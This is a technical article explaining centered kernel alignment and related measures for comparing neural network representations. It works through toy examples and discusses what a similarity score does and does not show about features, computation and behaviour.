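# CKA and related similarity measures as evidence about the internal representations of neural networks

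## What it means to compare two networks' representations

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, measures how similarly two neural networks respond to the same inputs. It compares the internal activity of one layer from each network and gives a score between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that both layers arrange the inputs in the same way, apart from certain differences that CKA is designed to ignore. CKA can also compare two layers of one network, or one layer before and after further training. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts CKA among the most widely used measures of this kind, though interpreting a high score is harder than calculating one.

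### A layer as a table of numbers

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer consists of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. The result for a given input is the unit's activation.

Networks A and B both receive the state of two switches, each off (0) or on (1), and output 1 when exactly one switch is on. Both have a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of two units. In network A, the first unit subtracts the second switch from the first and replaces any negative result with 0. The second unit does the same with the switches reversed, and the output is the sum of the two units. In network B, the first unit adds the switches, while the second adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. The output is the first unit minus twice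 the second.

| Switches | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| off, on | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| on, off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| on, on | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The two columns under A are its representation matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's representation this way, and defines a similarity measure as a rule that turns two such matrices, built from the same inputs, into one number. A representation therefore depends on which inputs are chosen. A complete description of a unit would list its response to every possible input, which nobody can compute, so *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) uses its responses over a finite dataset.

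We can also read each row as the coordinates of a point. The layer is then a cloud of points, and the distances among them are its geometry. In A, "off, off" and "on, on" fall on the same spot, while the other two inputs lie apart. In B, "off, on" and "on, off" coincide. Linear CKA, the standard version, gives this pair of layers a score of 0.04, although the two networks' outputs match on all four inputs.

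The last column of the table holds the output embeddings, the vectors a model produces for its inputs. An output embedding usually comes from the last layer or, in a language model, from averaging over the tokens (word fragments) of a text. Here it has a single entry. A and B have the same output embeddings on these inputs, but their hidden layers are nearly unrelated. Representational similarity is agreement between two networks' internal activity, while functional similarity is agreement between their outputs or behaviour, and the two need different tools. In a classifier, each output column stands for a fixed class. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a measure that ignores column order would therefore treat two models as equivalent even if they gave full confidence to different classes.

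### Why units do not line up

Comparing unit 1 of one network with unit 1 of another doesn't work, because training doesn't fix the order of units. If A's two units swap places and keep their weights, the network computes the same function. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested how well networks can be matched by reordering their units alone. They trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting weights, with final accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other, and then looked for each unit's best match in another network by correlating responses. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3, so some features appeared in both networks and others had no counterpart, at least in any single unit. One explanation they offer is that one network might use six units for human faces and another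 only five, which leaves the sixth without a match.

Networks also mix their features differently. Suppose network C has one unit proportional to the sum of A's two units and another proportional to their difference, scaled so that together they rotate the points by 45 degrees. The distances between inputs are the same as in A, and a change in the next layer's weights could undo the rotation. Yet the best one-to-one pairing of units between A and C gives correlations of only 0.82 and 0.58. Raghu and colleagues show the same thing in trained networks. On a small regression task, the most active neurons of two networks looked quite different, but suitably chosen combinations of neurons responded almost identically, up to a change of sign.

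Layers can also differ in width. The classifiers that Li and colleagues trained have 96 channels in their first layer and 4,096 units in their sixth, so there is no one-to-one pairing between them. A table of how similar each input is to every other input avoids these problems. For a thousand inputs, it has a thousand rows and a thousand columns whatever the layer's width, and reordering or rotating the units does not change it. If similarity is measured by multiplying two inputs' activations unit by unit and summing the products, the table is called a Gram matrix. CKA measures how closely two Gram matrices agree.

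### From brain recordings to CKA

Philosophers and neuroscientists faced the problem first. According to the supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, Paul Churchland proposed in the 1990s that we could compare how two people represent an object by comparing positions in the space of their neural activity. But two brains do not share a set of axes. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, faced a practical form of this difficulty when they wanted to test computer models against brain scans, because there is no rule for matching the units of a model to small volumes of brain tissue. Their method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), does not require this matching. The researcher records the activity pattern for each stimulus, computes the dissimilarity of every pair of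 patterns (often one minus their correlation), and correlates the resulting table with the table from another brain region, another species or a model (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013, *Representational geometry*).

Machine learning researchers at first used a different method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which treats each layer as the space spanned by its neurons' responses. It discards the directions with little variance, finds the pairs of directions in the two layers that correlate most strongly, and averages those correlations. Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to compare layers during training with their final state, and found that layers near the input settled first. They also found that keeping only 25 well-chosen directions in a 512-unit layer preserved nearly all of an image classifier's accuracy.

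In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues revived the idea of comparing pairwise tables, in the form of CKA. Their case for it rested largely on a sanity check. They trained ten image networks of identical design from different random starts, then tested whether the layer each measure picked as most similar in another network was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA picked correctly 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the better of two versions of SVCCA 15.1%. This large gap did not carry over to Transformers, the design behind today's language models, where all the measures passed. The check tests only whether a measure ranks layers sensibly and does not establish what a score of, say, 0.7 means. Kornblith and colleagues call the underlying problem "ill-defined", since it is unclear which aspects of a representation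 a measure ought to capture.

Klabunde and colleagues list studies that have since used the scores to examine changes during training, the effects of width and depth, differences between supervised and unsupervised learning, robustness, and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) and *RL's Razor* (2025) both use CKA to study how networks lose old skills while learning new ones. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) cites mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks from their hidden activity, as a reason for needing principled comparisons.

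### Four conclusions from one score

A CKA of 0.95 between two layers roughly means that they have the same geometry on the inputs tested, so they place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart. Even that conclusion depends on the measure chosen. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) notes that measures built on different notions of correspondence can disagree about which systems are alike. As the switch networks show, a high score does not imply that the layers pick up the same features of the inputs, that the networks carry out the same computation step for step, or that they behave the same way.

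Behaviour is the easiest to separate from representation. If we keep A's hidden layer and change only the last step, so that the output is the first unit alone, the representation matrix is identical and CKA is exactly 1. But the network now answers 0 to "off, on", where A answers 1. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) make the general point in *Not all solutions are created equal* that what a network does can change entirely in the layers downstream of the one being compared. According to Klabunde and colleagues, if two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the difference, as it does here.

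A theorem in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) seems to contradict this, but only because it uses different definitions. The paper proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task derived from the input. It calls two layers representationally similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input, and functionally similar if a perfect readout could extract the same answers from either. A and its altered copy still give different answers as built, but they meet this definition of functional similarity because anyone could fit a new last step to the copy and recover the original task.

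Two networks can have identical representation matrices on a set of test inputs while reading different features. Suppose we add a lamp beside the first switch, and in all four test inputs the lamp is lit exactly when that switch is on. A network that reads the lamp wherever A reads the switch will produce the same representation matrix as A, but the two will differ if the switch is on and the bulb has failed. Photographs contain many such correlated features, since objects come with typical backgrounds, textures and colours. This is a concern in neuroscience, where image classifiers with high RSA scores against visual cortex have gained a reputation as good models of biological vision. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* contrasts those scores with the same networks' failure to account for most results from psychological experiments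 on vision, and shows that high scores are easy to obtain between two systems that classify objects.

Two networks can also have the same or nearly the same geometry but compute their answers differently. A network could produce exactly A's similarity table by first working out, in an earlier layer, whether both switches are on, and then subtracting the result from each switch. If we instead copy B's two hidden units into A and give them output weights of zero, A computes its answer exactly as before, but its CKA with B rises from 0.04 to 0.92. Tripling the activations of the copied units raises it above 0.99. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, did much the same on this problem, known as exclusive or. Ordinary training from random starts produced six distinct two-unit solutions in two families,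 and similarity tables from different families were nearly uncorrelated. They then moved a network's table towards that of the opposite family by adding a unit with no influence on the output, duplicating it and rescaling the copies. The critique *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* applies this to interpretability, arguing that standard alignment measures cannot show whether two networks share circuits or merely produce aggregate outputs that look the same.

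These cases may be contrived, since trained networks may not contain many idle units. Braun and colleagues showed how much freedom exists in principle. They took a network of 1,024 hidden units trained to recognise handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden activity until the plotted points formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted label on the training set. But they also proved that, in two-layer linear networks, this freedom disappears among solutions that keep their weights as small as possible. The data alone then determine the similarity table. Common training methods plausibly favour small weights, so geometry may well reflect the task in many real networks. Even then, geometry would not determine what a network outputs, because the formula for the table includes the input patterns that matter and how strongly each one counts, but not the outputs they lead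 to. Two such networks trained to give opposite answers to every input would have identical tables and a CKA of 1.

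## How CKA is computed and what it ignores

Linear CKA takes two representation matrices, X and Y, which hold the responses of two layers to the same n inputs. It turns them into a score in four steps. Suppose that a layer of two units places four inputs at the corners of a square, with a at (1, 1), b at (1, −1), c at (−1, 1) and d at (−1, −1). A second layer does the same, except that its first unit responds three times as strongly, which stretches the square into a rectangle with a at (3, 1), b at (3, −1), c at (−3, 1) and d at (−3, −1).

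### From activations to a score

We first centre the columns by subtracting each unit's average activation over the n inputs, which moves the mean of the cloud of points to the origin. The square and the rectangle are already centred.

Next we form the two Gram matrices, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, where ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped. The entry for two inputs is their dot product, the sum of products described earlier. For a and b in the square, this is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. After centring, an entry is positive when two inputs deviate from the average in a similar direction and negative when they deviate in opposite directions. Each Gram matrix here has 16 entries but only a few distinct values.

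| Pair of inputs | Square | Rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Any input with itself | 2 | 10 |
| a with b, c with d | 0 | 8 |
| a with c, b with d | 0 | −8 |
| a with d, b with c | −2 | −10 |

The third step is to multiply the two Gram matrices entry by entry and add up the products. Each row of the table stands for four entries, so the total is 4 × (20 + 0 + 0 + 20) = 160. Dividing by (n − 1)² gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) introduced HSIC to test whether two sets of variables are statistically independent.

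HSIC depends on how large the activations are, so doubling every activation in one layer quadruples HSIC. The last step removes this dependence. We compute the same total for each layer paired with itself, which gives 32 for the square and 1,312 for the rectangle. The square root of their product is 204.9. Dividing the total for the two different layers, 160, by 204.9 gives a CKA of 0.78. The factors of (n − 1)² cancel in this division.

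Kornblith and colleagues also write linear CKA in terms of units:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX is the dot product, over all inputs, of one unit from Y with one unit from X. In the example, the matching units give 12 and 4 and the other pairs give 0, so the numerator is 144 + 16 = 160, as before. The two calculations give the same result because they add up the same products in a different order. Using YᵀX often takes much less computation and memory. With 10,000 inputs and two layers of 512 units, each Gram matrix has 100 million entries, while YᵀX has about 262,000.

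The formula keeps the score between 0 and 1. The numerator is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is 0 only if no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the score can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 only when one centred Gram matrix is a multiple of the other. When there are few inputs, unrelated layers score above 0 because the usual estimate of HSIC is biased upwards, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes.

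Centring can change the score a great deal. Without it, a unit that is active for every input adds a positive amount to every entry of its layer's Gram matrix, and two layers with such units look alike for that reason alone. The switch networks A and B, whose CKA is 0.04, would score 0.21 without centring. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) developed the centred measure to help learning algorithms choose among ways of measuring similarity. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* gives a starker example, in which points at −1 on a line have the label −1 and points at +1 have the label +1, so position predicts the label perfectly. If similarity is the dot product plus 1, the uncentred alignment between positions and labels is only 0.71 when the groups are equal in size, while the centred alignment is 1 for any mix of the two groups.

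They also measured the correlation between alignment with the labels and accuracy on five real datasets. Centring made almost no difference on three of them, but without it the correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.86 on the fourth and from 0.95 to −0.45 on the fifth.

### The score in principal components

Rewriting the formula shows which parts of a representation the score depends on most. A principal component is one of the uncorrelated directions of a representation, and the components come in order of how much variance each carries. Every input has a position along each component. We list the n positions along component i of X, rescale the list to length 1 and call it uᵢ. The Gram matrix is then a sum of simple tables, one for each component:

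XXᵀ = λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + …

The Gram eigenvalue λᵢ equals n − 1 times the variance along component i. Similarly, YYᵀ is a sum of the matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ, weighted by the eigenvalues μⱼ.

When we multiply the two sums entry by entry and add up, every component of X meets every component of Y. The tables uᵢuᵢᵀ and wⱼwⱼᵀ contribute the square of the dot product of uᵢ and wⱼ. Both lists are centred and have length 1, so this dot product is simply the correlation rᵢⱼ between the two components across the inputs. For a layer paired with itself, each component correlates perfectly with itself and not at all with the others, which leaves the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Therefore:

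CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ rᵢⱼ² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² × Σⱼ μⱼ²)

CKA weights each pair of components by the product of their two Gram eigenvalues. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, use the same form to compare brain recordings with models. They point out that dropping the eigenvalues gives a measure very close to canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which SVCCA uses.

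In the example, the square's eigenvalues are 4 and 4, and the rectangle's are 36 and 4. Each of the rectangle's axes correlates perfectly with an axis of the square, but the long axis contributes 4 × 36 = 144 of the 160 in the numerator. Suppose we replace the rectangle's second unit with one that responds +1 to a and d and −1 to b and c, a pattern uncorrelated with either unit of the square. The second layer has then lost one of the two features, but CKA falls only from 0.78 to 0.70.

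The weighting becomes steeper when both layers have the same dominant directions. If one component has ten times the variance of another in both layers, a match on the larger one counts a hundred times as much. To find which components two image classifiers with different random initializations shared, Kornblith and colleagues applied one network's Gram matrix to the components of the other's. The matrices acted alike on the large components, but these made up a small part of each layer. In the last hidden layer, which has 64 units, the shared part had about 10 dimensions, the same as the number of image classes, so a high CKA for that layer is weak evidence about the other fifty or so. Kornblith and colleagues leave open whether another weighting would work better.

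*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) cites a result that linear CKA measures how well the best linear readouts from two layers agree, on average over many possible tasks. In high dimensions, however, the score can be manipulated without changing a network's behaviour much, so the paper uses CKA only to describe global geometry, not as a sign that two layers serve the same tasks.

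### Changes that leave the score alone

Linear CKA depends only on the distances among the inputs. Williams (2025) proves in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* that comparing squared distances gives the same score as comparing dot products if we centre the rows and columns of both tables. For example, in the square, the squared distances from a to a, b, c and d are 0, 4, 4 and 8. Multiplying them by −½ gives 0, −2, −2 and −4. Centring the table then adds 2 to each, which gives a's entries in the Gram matrix, 2, 0, 0 and −2.

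Any change that preserves the distances between points therefore preserves the score. Rotating or reflecting the points, which includes reordering the units, has no effect. Neither does adding a constant to a unit's activations, because centring removes it. Multiplying a whole layer by one number does change the distances, but all in the same proportion, and normalisation cancels that.

Of these, rotation matters most to anyone who wants to interpret individual units. If we rotate the square by 45 degrees, its first unit responds only to b and c, and its second only to a and d. Before the rotation, both units responded to all four inputs. A researcher who studied the units one at a time would describe the two layers quite differently, yet their Gram matrices are identical and CKA is 1. CKA therefore cannot show whether recognisable features are each represented by a single unit or spread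 over many. Ignoring rotation is a design choice, and *Geometric Stability* (2026) proposes a measure that divides the units at random into groups and ignores reordering but not rotation.

Stretching a single unit changes CKA, as the rectangle shows. Further stretching lowers the score towards 0.71, the value it would have if the second unit always output zero. The score can be much lower when both layers are stretched. If one layer triples the first unit of the square and another triples the second, their CKA is 0.22, even though rescaling the units of either layer recovers the other.

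Duplicating a unit has the same effect as scaling up its activations. Replacing the square's first unit with nine identical copies produces exactly the rectangle's Gram matrix, because it multiplies that unit's contribution to every dot product by nine, just as tripling its activations does. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists unequal scaling, duplication, redundant features and biased measurement among the factors that change linear CKA, even between systems that match exactly by the paper's own criteria. Copying every unit the same number of times doesn't change CKA, since it multiplies the whole Gram matrix by a constant.

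### Why CKA does not ignore every linear map

Rotating a layer and stretching one of its units are both invertible linear maps. They replace the activations X with XA, where A is a matrix whose effect another matrix can undo. A good argument for ignoring all such maps is that the network still computes the same function if X changes to XA and the next layer's weights W change to A⁻¹W. Raghu and colleagues favoured this kind of invariance when they introduced SVCCA.

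A similarity measure that ignores rotations, reflections and the scale of individual units also ignores every invertible linear map, because every such map consists of a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation or reflection.

Kornblith and colleagues object that a measure invariant to every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs. Suppose there are five inputs and a layer has five units, and no input's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. Some invertible linear map then turns X into a table in which each input activates only its own unit. The same is true of any other five-unit layer that meets this condition, including an untrained one with random weights. Because these maps don't change the score, all such layers receive the same score against any given layer, whatever they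 have learned.

For wider layers, where X and Y each have n rows and more than n columns, we first add rows to both to make square, invertible matrices X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ then maps X onto Y exactly, so a measure that is unchanged by A cannot distinguish X from Y. Centring removes one dimension, so for centred data the problem begins at n − 1 units.

In practice, a network layer can have more activations than there are training images. A convolutional layer with 96 channels, like the early ones in some of Kornblith and colleagues' networks, produces 98,304 activations for an image of 32 by 32 pixels, while CIFAR-10, the image collection they used, has 50,000 training images. They call a measure that needs more images than the network trained on "somewhat unnatural". But the theorem does not apply when inputs far outnumber units, as they would for a 512-unit layer tested on all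 50,000 images. It shows that a measure must give up some invariance when inputs are scarce, but it does not establish that the measure should keep the invariances CKA keeps.

Their second argument, which does not depend on the number of inputs, is that the scale of a direction carries information because training is sensitive to it. In a linear network, gradient descent (the usual training method, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce error) learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching the inputs changes training but rotating them does not. The researchers also found that networks with different random starts developed similar large principal components. In Transformers, the two main kinds of layer, attention and feed-forward, differed in the scale of their features in the same way across networks. CKA detected this pattern, but CCA could not because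 it ignores scale.

This is evidence about what training tends to produce, but it doesn't answer the original objection. In a network whose units replace negative values with 0, as in the switch networks, we can triple one unit's activations and divide its outgoing weights by three. The outputs stay the same, but CKA with the original layer drops below 1, perhaps far below if that unit matters to the geometry. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether we are asking about the function a network computes or the geometry that training gave it.

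### Gaussian kernels and bandwidth

The dot product is only one way to measure the similarity of two inputs. A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a dot product between them, possibly after mapping them into a new space with many more dimensions. Replacing the entries of the Gram matrices with the values of another kernel, and then centring and normalising as before, gives another version of CKA. The most common alternative is the Gaussian or radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

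k(x, x′) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance between the two inputs' activations and σ is the bandwidth. The kernel is 1 when the inputs coincide, 0.61 when they are one bandwidth apart and 0.01 when they are three apart. At larger distances it barely changes. Williams describes the kernel as preserving small distances and flattening large ones. A small bandwidth therefore makes CKA depend more on which inputs are close neighbours and less on the overall layout.

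Kornblith and colleagues set the bandwidth as a fraction of the median distance between inputs, separately for each layer. Without some such rule, multiplying a layer's activations by a constant would change the score. With the rule in place, the square and the rectangle give these values:

| Bandwidth, as a multiple of the median distance | RBF CKA |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
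| 1 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.780 |
| Linear CKA, for comparison | 0.781 |

The score of 1.00 at the top is an artefact of a bandwidth too small to reveal local structure. When the bandwidth is much smaller than any distance, each input is similar only to itself. Both Gram matrices then have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so any two layers get a score near 1 as long as no two inputs coincide.

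At the other end of the table, where σ is large, RBF CKA converges to the linear score. Alvarez, in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, proves that this always happens. If σ is large compared with every distance, d² / 2σ² is close to 0, and for a small number z, exp(−z) is nearly 1 − z. Each entry of the Gram matrix is then roughly 1 − d² / 2σ². Centring removes the 1, which is the same in every entry, and leaves the centred matrix of −½d² values, divided by σ². As in the square, that centred matrix is the centred linear Gram matrix, and normalisation cancels the division by σ². As σ grows, the gap between the two scores shrinks at least as fast as 1/σ².

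The proof depends on centring. Alvarez gives an example with two inputs in which uncentred alignment is 1 for the Gaussian kernel at every bandwidth but 0.80 for the linear kernel, so the Gaussian value does not approach the linear one as the bandwidth grows. A later paper, *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (Alvarez, 2026), traces the limit to the space into which the Gaussian kernel maps the inputs. As the bandwidth grows, distances in that space become proportional to the original distances, so other methods that rely on distances in that space should also become linear.

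Alvarez defines eccentricity as the largest distance between two inputs divided by the median distance. RBF CKA can differ noticeably from linear CKA only if the bandwidth, in multiples of the median distance, is below the eccentricity. The eccentricity is 1.41 for the square and 1.05 for the rectangle, which fits the table. Alvarez tested the rule on small networks trained on twelve datasets, with 50 training runs for each dataset and network size. The bandwidth at which the two scores began to converge at the predicted rate rose with eccentricity (correlation 0.85). At bandwidths of a quarter of the median distance or less, the scores differed by more than 20% on several classification datasets and by more than 70% on one. For most of the regression datasets, where the networks predicted a quantity instead of a class, the difference stayed fairly small at every bandwidth.

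Outliers raise the eccentricity because they increase the largest distance and barely affect the median. Eccentricity is usually lower in wide layers, because distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly equal. In a wide layer, RBF CKA with a bandwidth well above the median distance will reproduce linear CKA almost exactly, so agreement between the two adds almost no evidence. Kornblith and colleagues used smaller bandwidths, at which the two could have differed, but found similar results in most experiments and made linear CKA their default. In their layer-matching test, however, RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance got only 80.6% of the matches right, well below linear CKA.

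## How other similarity measures differ from CKA

Most alternatives to CKA either fit a map that lines up the units of two layers, or compare tables of how each layer relates every pair of inputs. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) draw this distinction in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, and cite a survey of more than 30 measures. Canonical correlation analysis, linear regression and Procrustes distance fit a map, while representational similarity analysis compares tables, as CKA does. Some other measures use only nearest neighbours or the topology of the cloud of points. The measures vary in which differences between layers they ignore and in how much weight they give to directions with little variance.

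Three variants of the square from the last section show how the measures disagree. In the rectangle, the first unit responds three times as strongly as in the square. The altered rectangle has the same change, and its second unit is also replaced by an unrelated one. The third variant is the square rotated by 45 degrees.

| Similarity to the square | Rectangle | Altered rectangle | Rotated square |
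|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| PWCCA, weights from the variant | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Regression, predicting the variant | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| RSA, rank correlation of distances | 0.87 | 0 | 1 |
| Procrustes, cosine | 0.89 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.78 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Soft matching, correlation | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the units in one layer and a weighted sum of the units in the other whose values correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds the next-best pair of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones from its own layer, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. The correlations between the paired sums, ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, are called the canonical correlations.

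We can get all of them at once. After centring both layers, we whiten them, which means rescaling each cloud of points so that it has the same variance in every direction:

Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2)

The canonical correlations ρ₁, …, ρₚ are the singular values of Q_YᵀQ_X, the factors by which this matrix stretches space along its main axes. The usual score is their mean, (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ) / p, where p is the number of units in the narrower layer. Some researchers average the squares instead.

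Whitening turns the rectangle back into a square, so both canonical correlations are 1. CCA ignores every invertible linear map, which causes the drawback for wide layers described earlier. For the altered rectangle, the canonical correlations are 1 and 0. The mismatched unit has only a tenth of that layer's variance but counts for half the score. Kornblith and colleagues show that when two layers have the same width, the mean squared canonical correlation equals the linear CKA of the whitened layers, so whitening accounts for the whole difference between the two measures.

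Weighting all directions equally, as mean CCA does, is a problem in wide layers. In the 512-unit layer where 25 directions preserved nearly all of the accuracy, mean CCA gives the other 487 about 95% of the weight. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) found signs that many such directions are noise. They compared a layer during training with its final state and saw many canonical correlations still changing after the network's performance had levelled off. They also picked the 100 directions that agreed best and the 100 that agreed worst between an early step and the halfway point of training. The first group stayed stable, while the second quickly lost its correlation with the layer.

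SVCCA handles noise by dropping low-variance principal components before running CCA, usually keeping enough components to explain 99% of the variance. A small change in variance near the cut can therefore take a component from full weight to none. If we stretch the altered rectangle's long axis tenfold instead of threefold, it carries 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01%. SVCCA then drops the mismatched unit, and the score jumps from 0.5 to 1. SVCCA is therefore unaffected by a linear map only if the map leaves the same directions above the cut.

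Morcos and colleagues proposed a gradual version, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA):

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|

Here hᵢ lists the value of the layer's i-th weighted sum for each input, with the list rescaled to length 1, and xⱼ lists the activations of unit j. The weight αᵢ is large if hᵢ accounts for much of the layer's activity. For the altered rectangle, the weights are 6 and 2, which gives a score of 0.75. If we take the weights from the square instead, they are equal and the score is 0.5, so the score depends on which layer comes first. The score can also depend on the software, because *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* follows a reference implementation that sums the absolute values of hᵢ over the inputs instead of using the formula above.

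In a synthetic test by Morcos and colleagues, mean CCA increasingly underestimated what two layers had in common as the proportion of noise directions grew. SVCCA did better, and PWCCA barely changed. On real image classifiers, only PWCCA showed that networks trained on correct labels become more alike in their final two layers. But in the test on image networks where linear CKA matched almost every layer correctly, PWCCA matched only 11.1%. In Transformers, PWCCA did better than linear CKA, 96.1% to 86.0%, when Kornblith and colleagues measured activations straight after the attention or feed-forward operation.

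### Linear regression

A regression score is the share of one layer's variance that we can predict from weighted sums of the other layer's units:

R² = 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖² = ‖Q_YᵀX‖² / ‖X‖²

The weight matrix B can undo any invertible linear map of the predictor Y, so these maps don't change the score. For the predicted layer X, only rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale leave the score unchanged. Components of X count in proportion to their variance, but components of Y can predict perfectly however small their variance.

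Regression predicts the square perfectly from the rectangle, and the rectangle perfectly from the square. It also predicts 90% of the altered rectangle's variance from the square, missing only the small unit, but it predicts just 50% of the square's variance from the altered rectangle. Regression is similar to PWCCA. If we square the dot products and the correlations in the PWCCA formula, the weights for the altered rectangle become 36 and 4 and the score becomes 0.90, which matches the 90% from regression.

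Neuroscientists often use regression to predict brain responses from a network's activations. The network usually has far more units than there are images, so the regression can fit the data perfectly whatever the network has learned. The remedy is to penalise large weights and score predictions on images not used for fitting.

CCA, regression and linear CKA are special cases of one formula. In the last section, CKA weighted the squared correlation of each pair of components by λᵢμⱼ, the product of their Gram eigenvalues. Kornblith and colleagues consider the weight

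λᵢμⱼ / ((λᵢ + κ_X)(μⱼ + κ_Y))

If κ_X and κ_Y are both 0, every weight is 1, and the formula gives CCA. If both are very large, the weights become proportional to λᵢμⱼ and, after suitable normalisation, the formula gives linear CKA. If κ is very large for the predicted layer and 0 for the predictor, the formula gives regression. Intermediate values give compromises between these measures, but Kornblith and colleagues advise against them for exploratory work because tuning κ makes it harder to say what "similarity" means.

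### Representational similarity analysis

To compute an RSA score, we correlate the values above the diagonals of the two layers' dissimilarity tables, D_X and D_Y:

RSA(X, Y) = corr(upper triangle of D_X, upper triangle of D_Y)

RSA is a family of measures, since we have to choose both the dissimilarity and the correlation. If we use Euclidean distance, the square's points are 2 apart along the sides and 2.83 along the diagonals, while the rectangle's are 2 or 6 apart along the sides and 6.32 along the diagonals. The Spearman correlation between the square's distances and the rectangle's, which uses only their rank order, is 0.87. The ordinary correlation is 0.56, or 0.59 if we square the distances first. Linear CKA, which also works from the squared distances but centres them first, gives 0.78.

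RSA with Euclidean distances has the same invariances as linear CKA. Another common choice of distance is one minus the correlation between two activity patterns. With this distance, RSA is not invariant to rotation, because the correlation is calculated after subtracting each pattern's average over units, and a rotation changes that average.

RSA can be more sensitive to small components than CKA is because it ranks the distances, even though large components dominate them. In the altered rectangle, the input farthest from a is c, at 6.32, while d is 6 away. In the square, d is the farthest. The two distances in the rectangle differ by only 5%, but their order is the reverse of that in the square, and the Spearman score falls from 0.87 to 0. With thousands of pairs, any one reversal has little effect, but a layer with many nearly equal distances could produce an unstable ranking.

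### Procrustes distance

The Procrustes distance is what remains after we rotate or reflect one centred cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible:

d(X, Y) = min_Q ‖X − YQ‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗)

Q ranges over rotations and reflections, and ‖XᵀY‖∗, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. The singular value decomposition of XᵀY gives the best Q directly, without a search. For the square and the rectangle, the best Q is the identity, which leaves the points where they are. Each of the four points is then 2 away from its partner, so the distance is √(4 × 2²) = 4.

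This distance depends on overall scale. Dividing the nuclear norm by ‖X‖‖Y‖ removes the scale and gives the cosine of an angle. The singular values of XᵀY are 12 and 4, so the cosine is 16 / √(8 × 40) = 0.89 and the angle is 26.6 degrees.

CKA squares the same singular values before adding them, which gives 144 + 16. The long axis therefore contributes 90% of CKA's numerator, compared with 75% of the Procrustes numerator. If one matched component has ten times the variance of another in both layers, it counts a hundred times as much in CKA, ten times as much in Procrustes, and the same in CCA. This is why replacing the rectangle's small unit lowers the Procrustes cosine by 0.22 but CKA by only 0.08. Procrustes is a reasonable choice for someone who wants variance to matter but worries that CKA reflects little beyond the largest components.

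### What makes a score a distance

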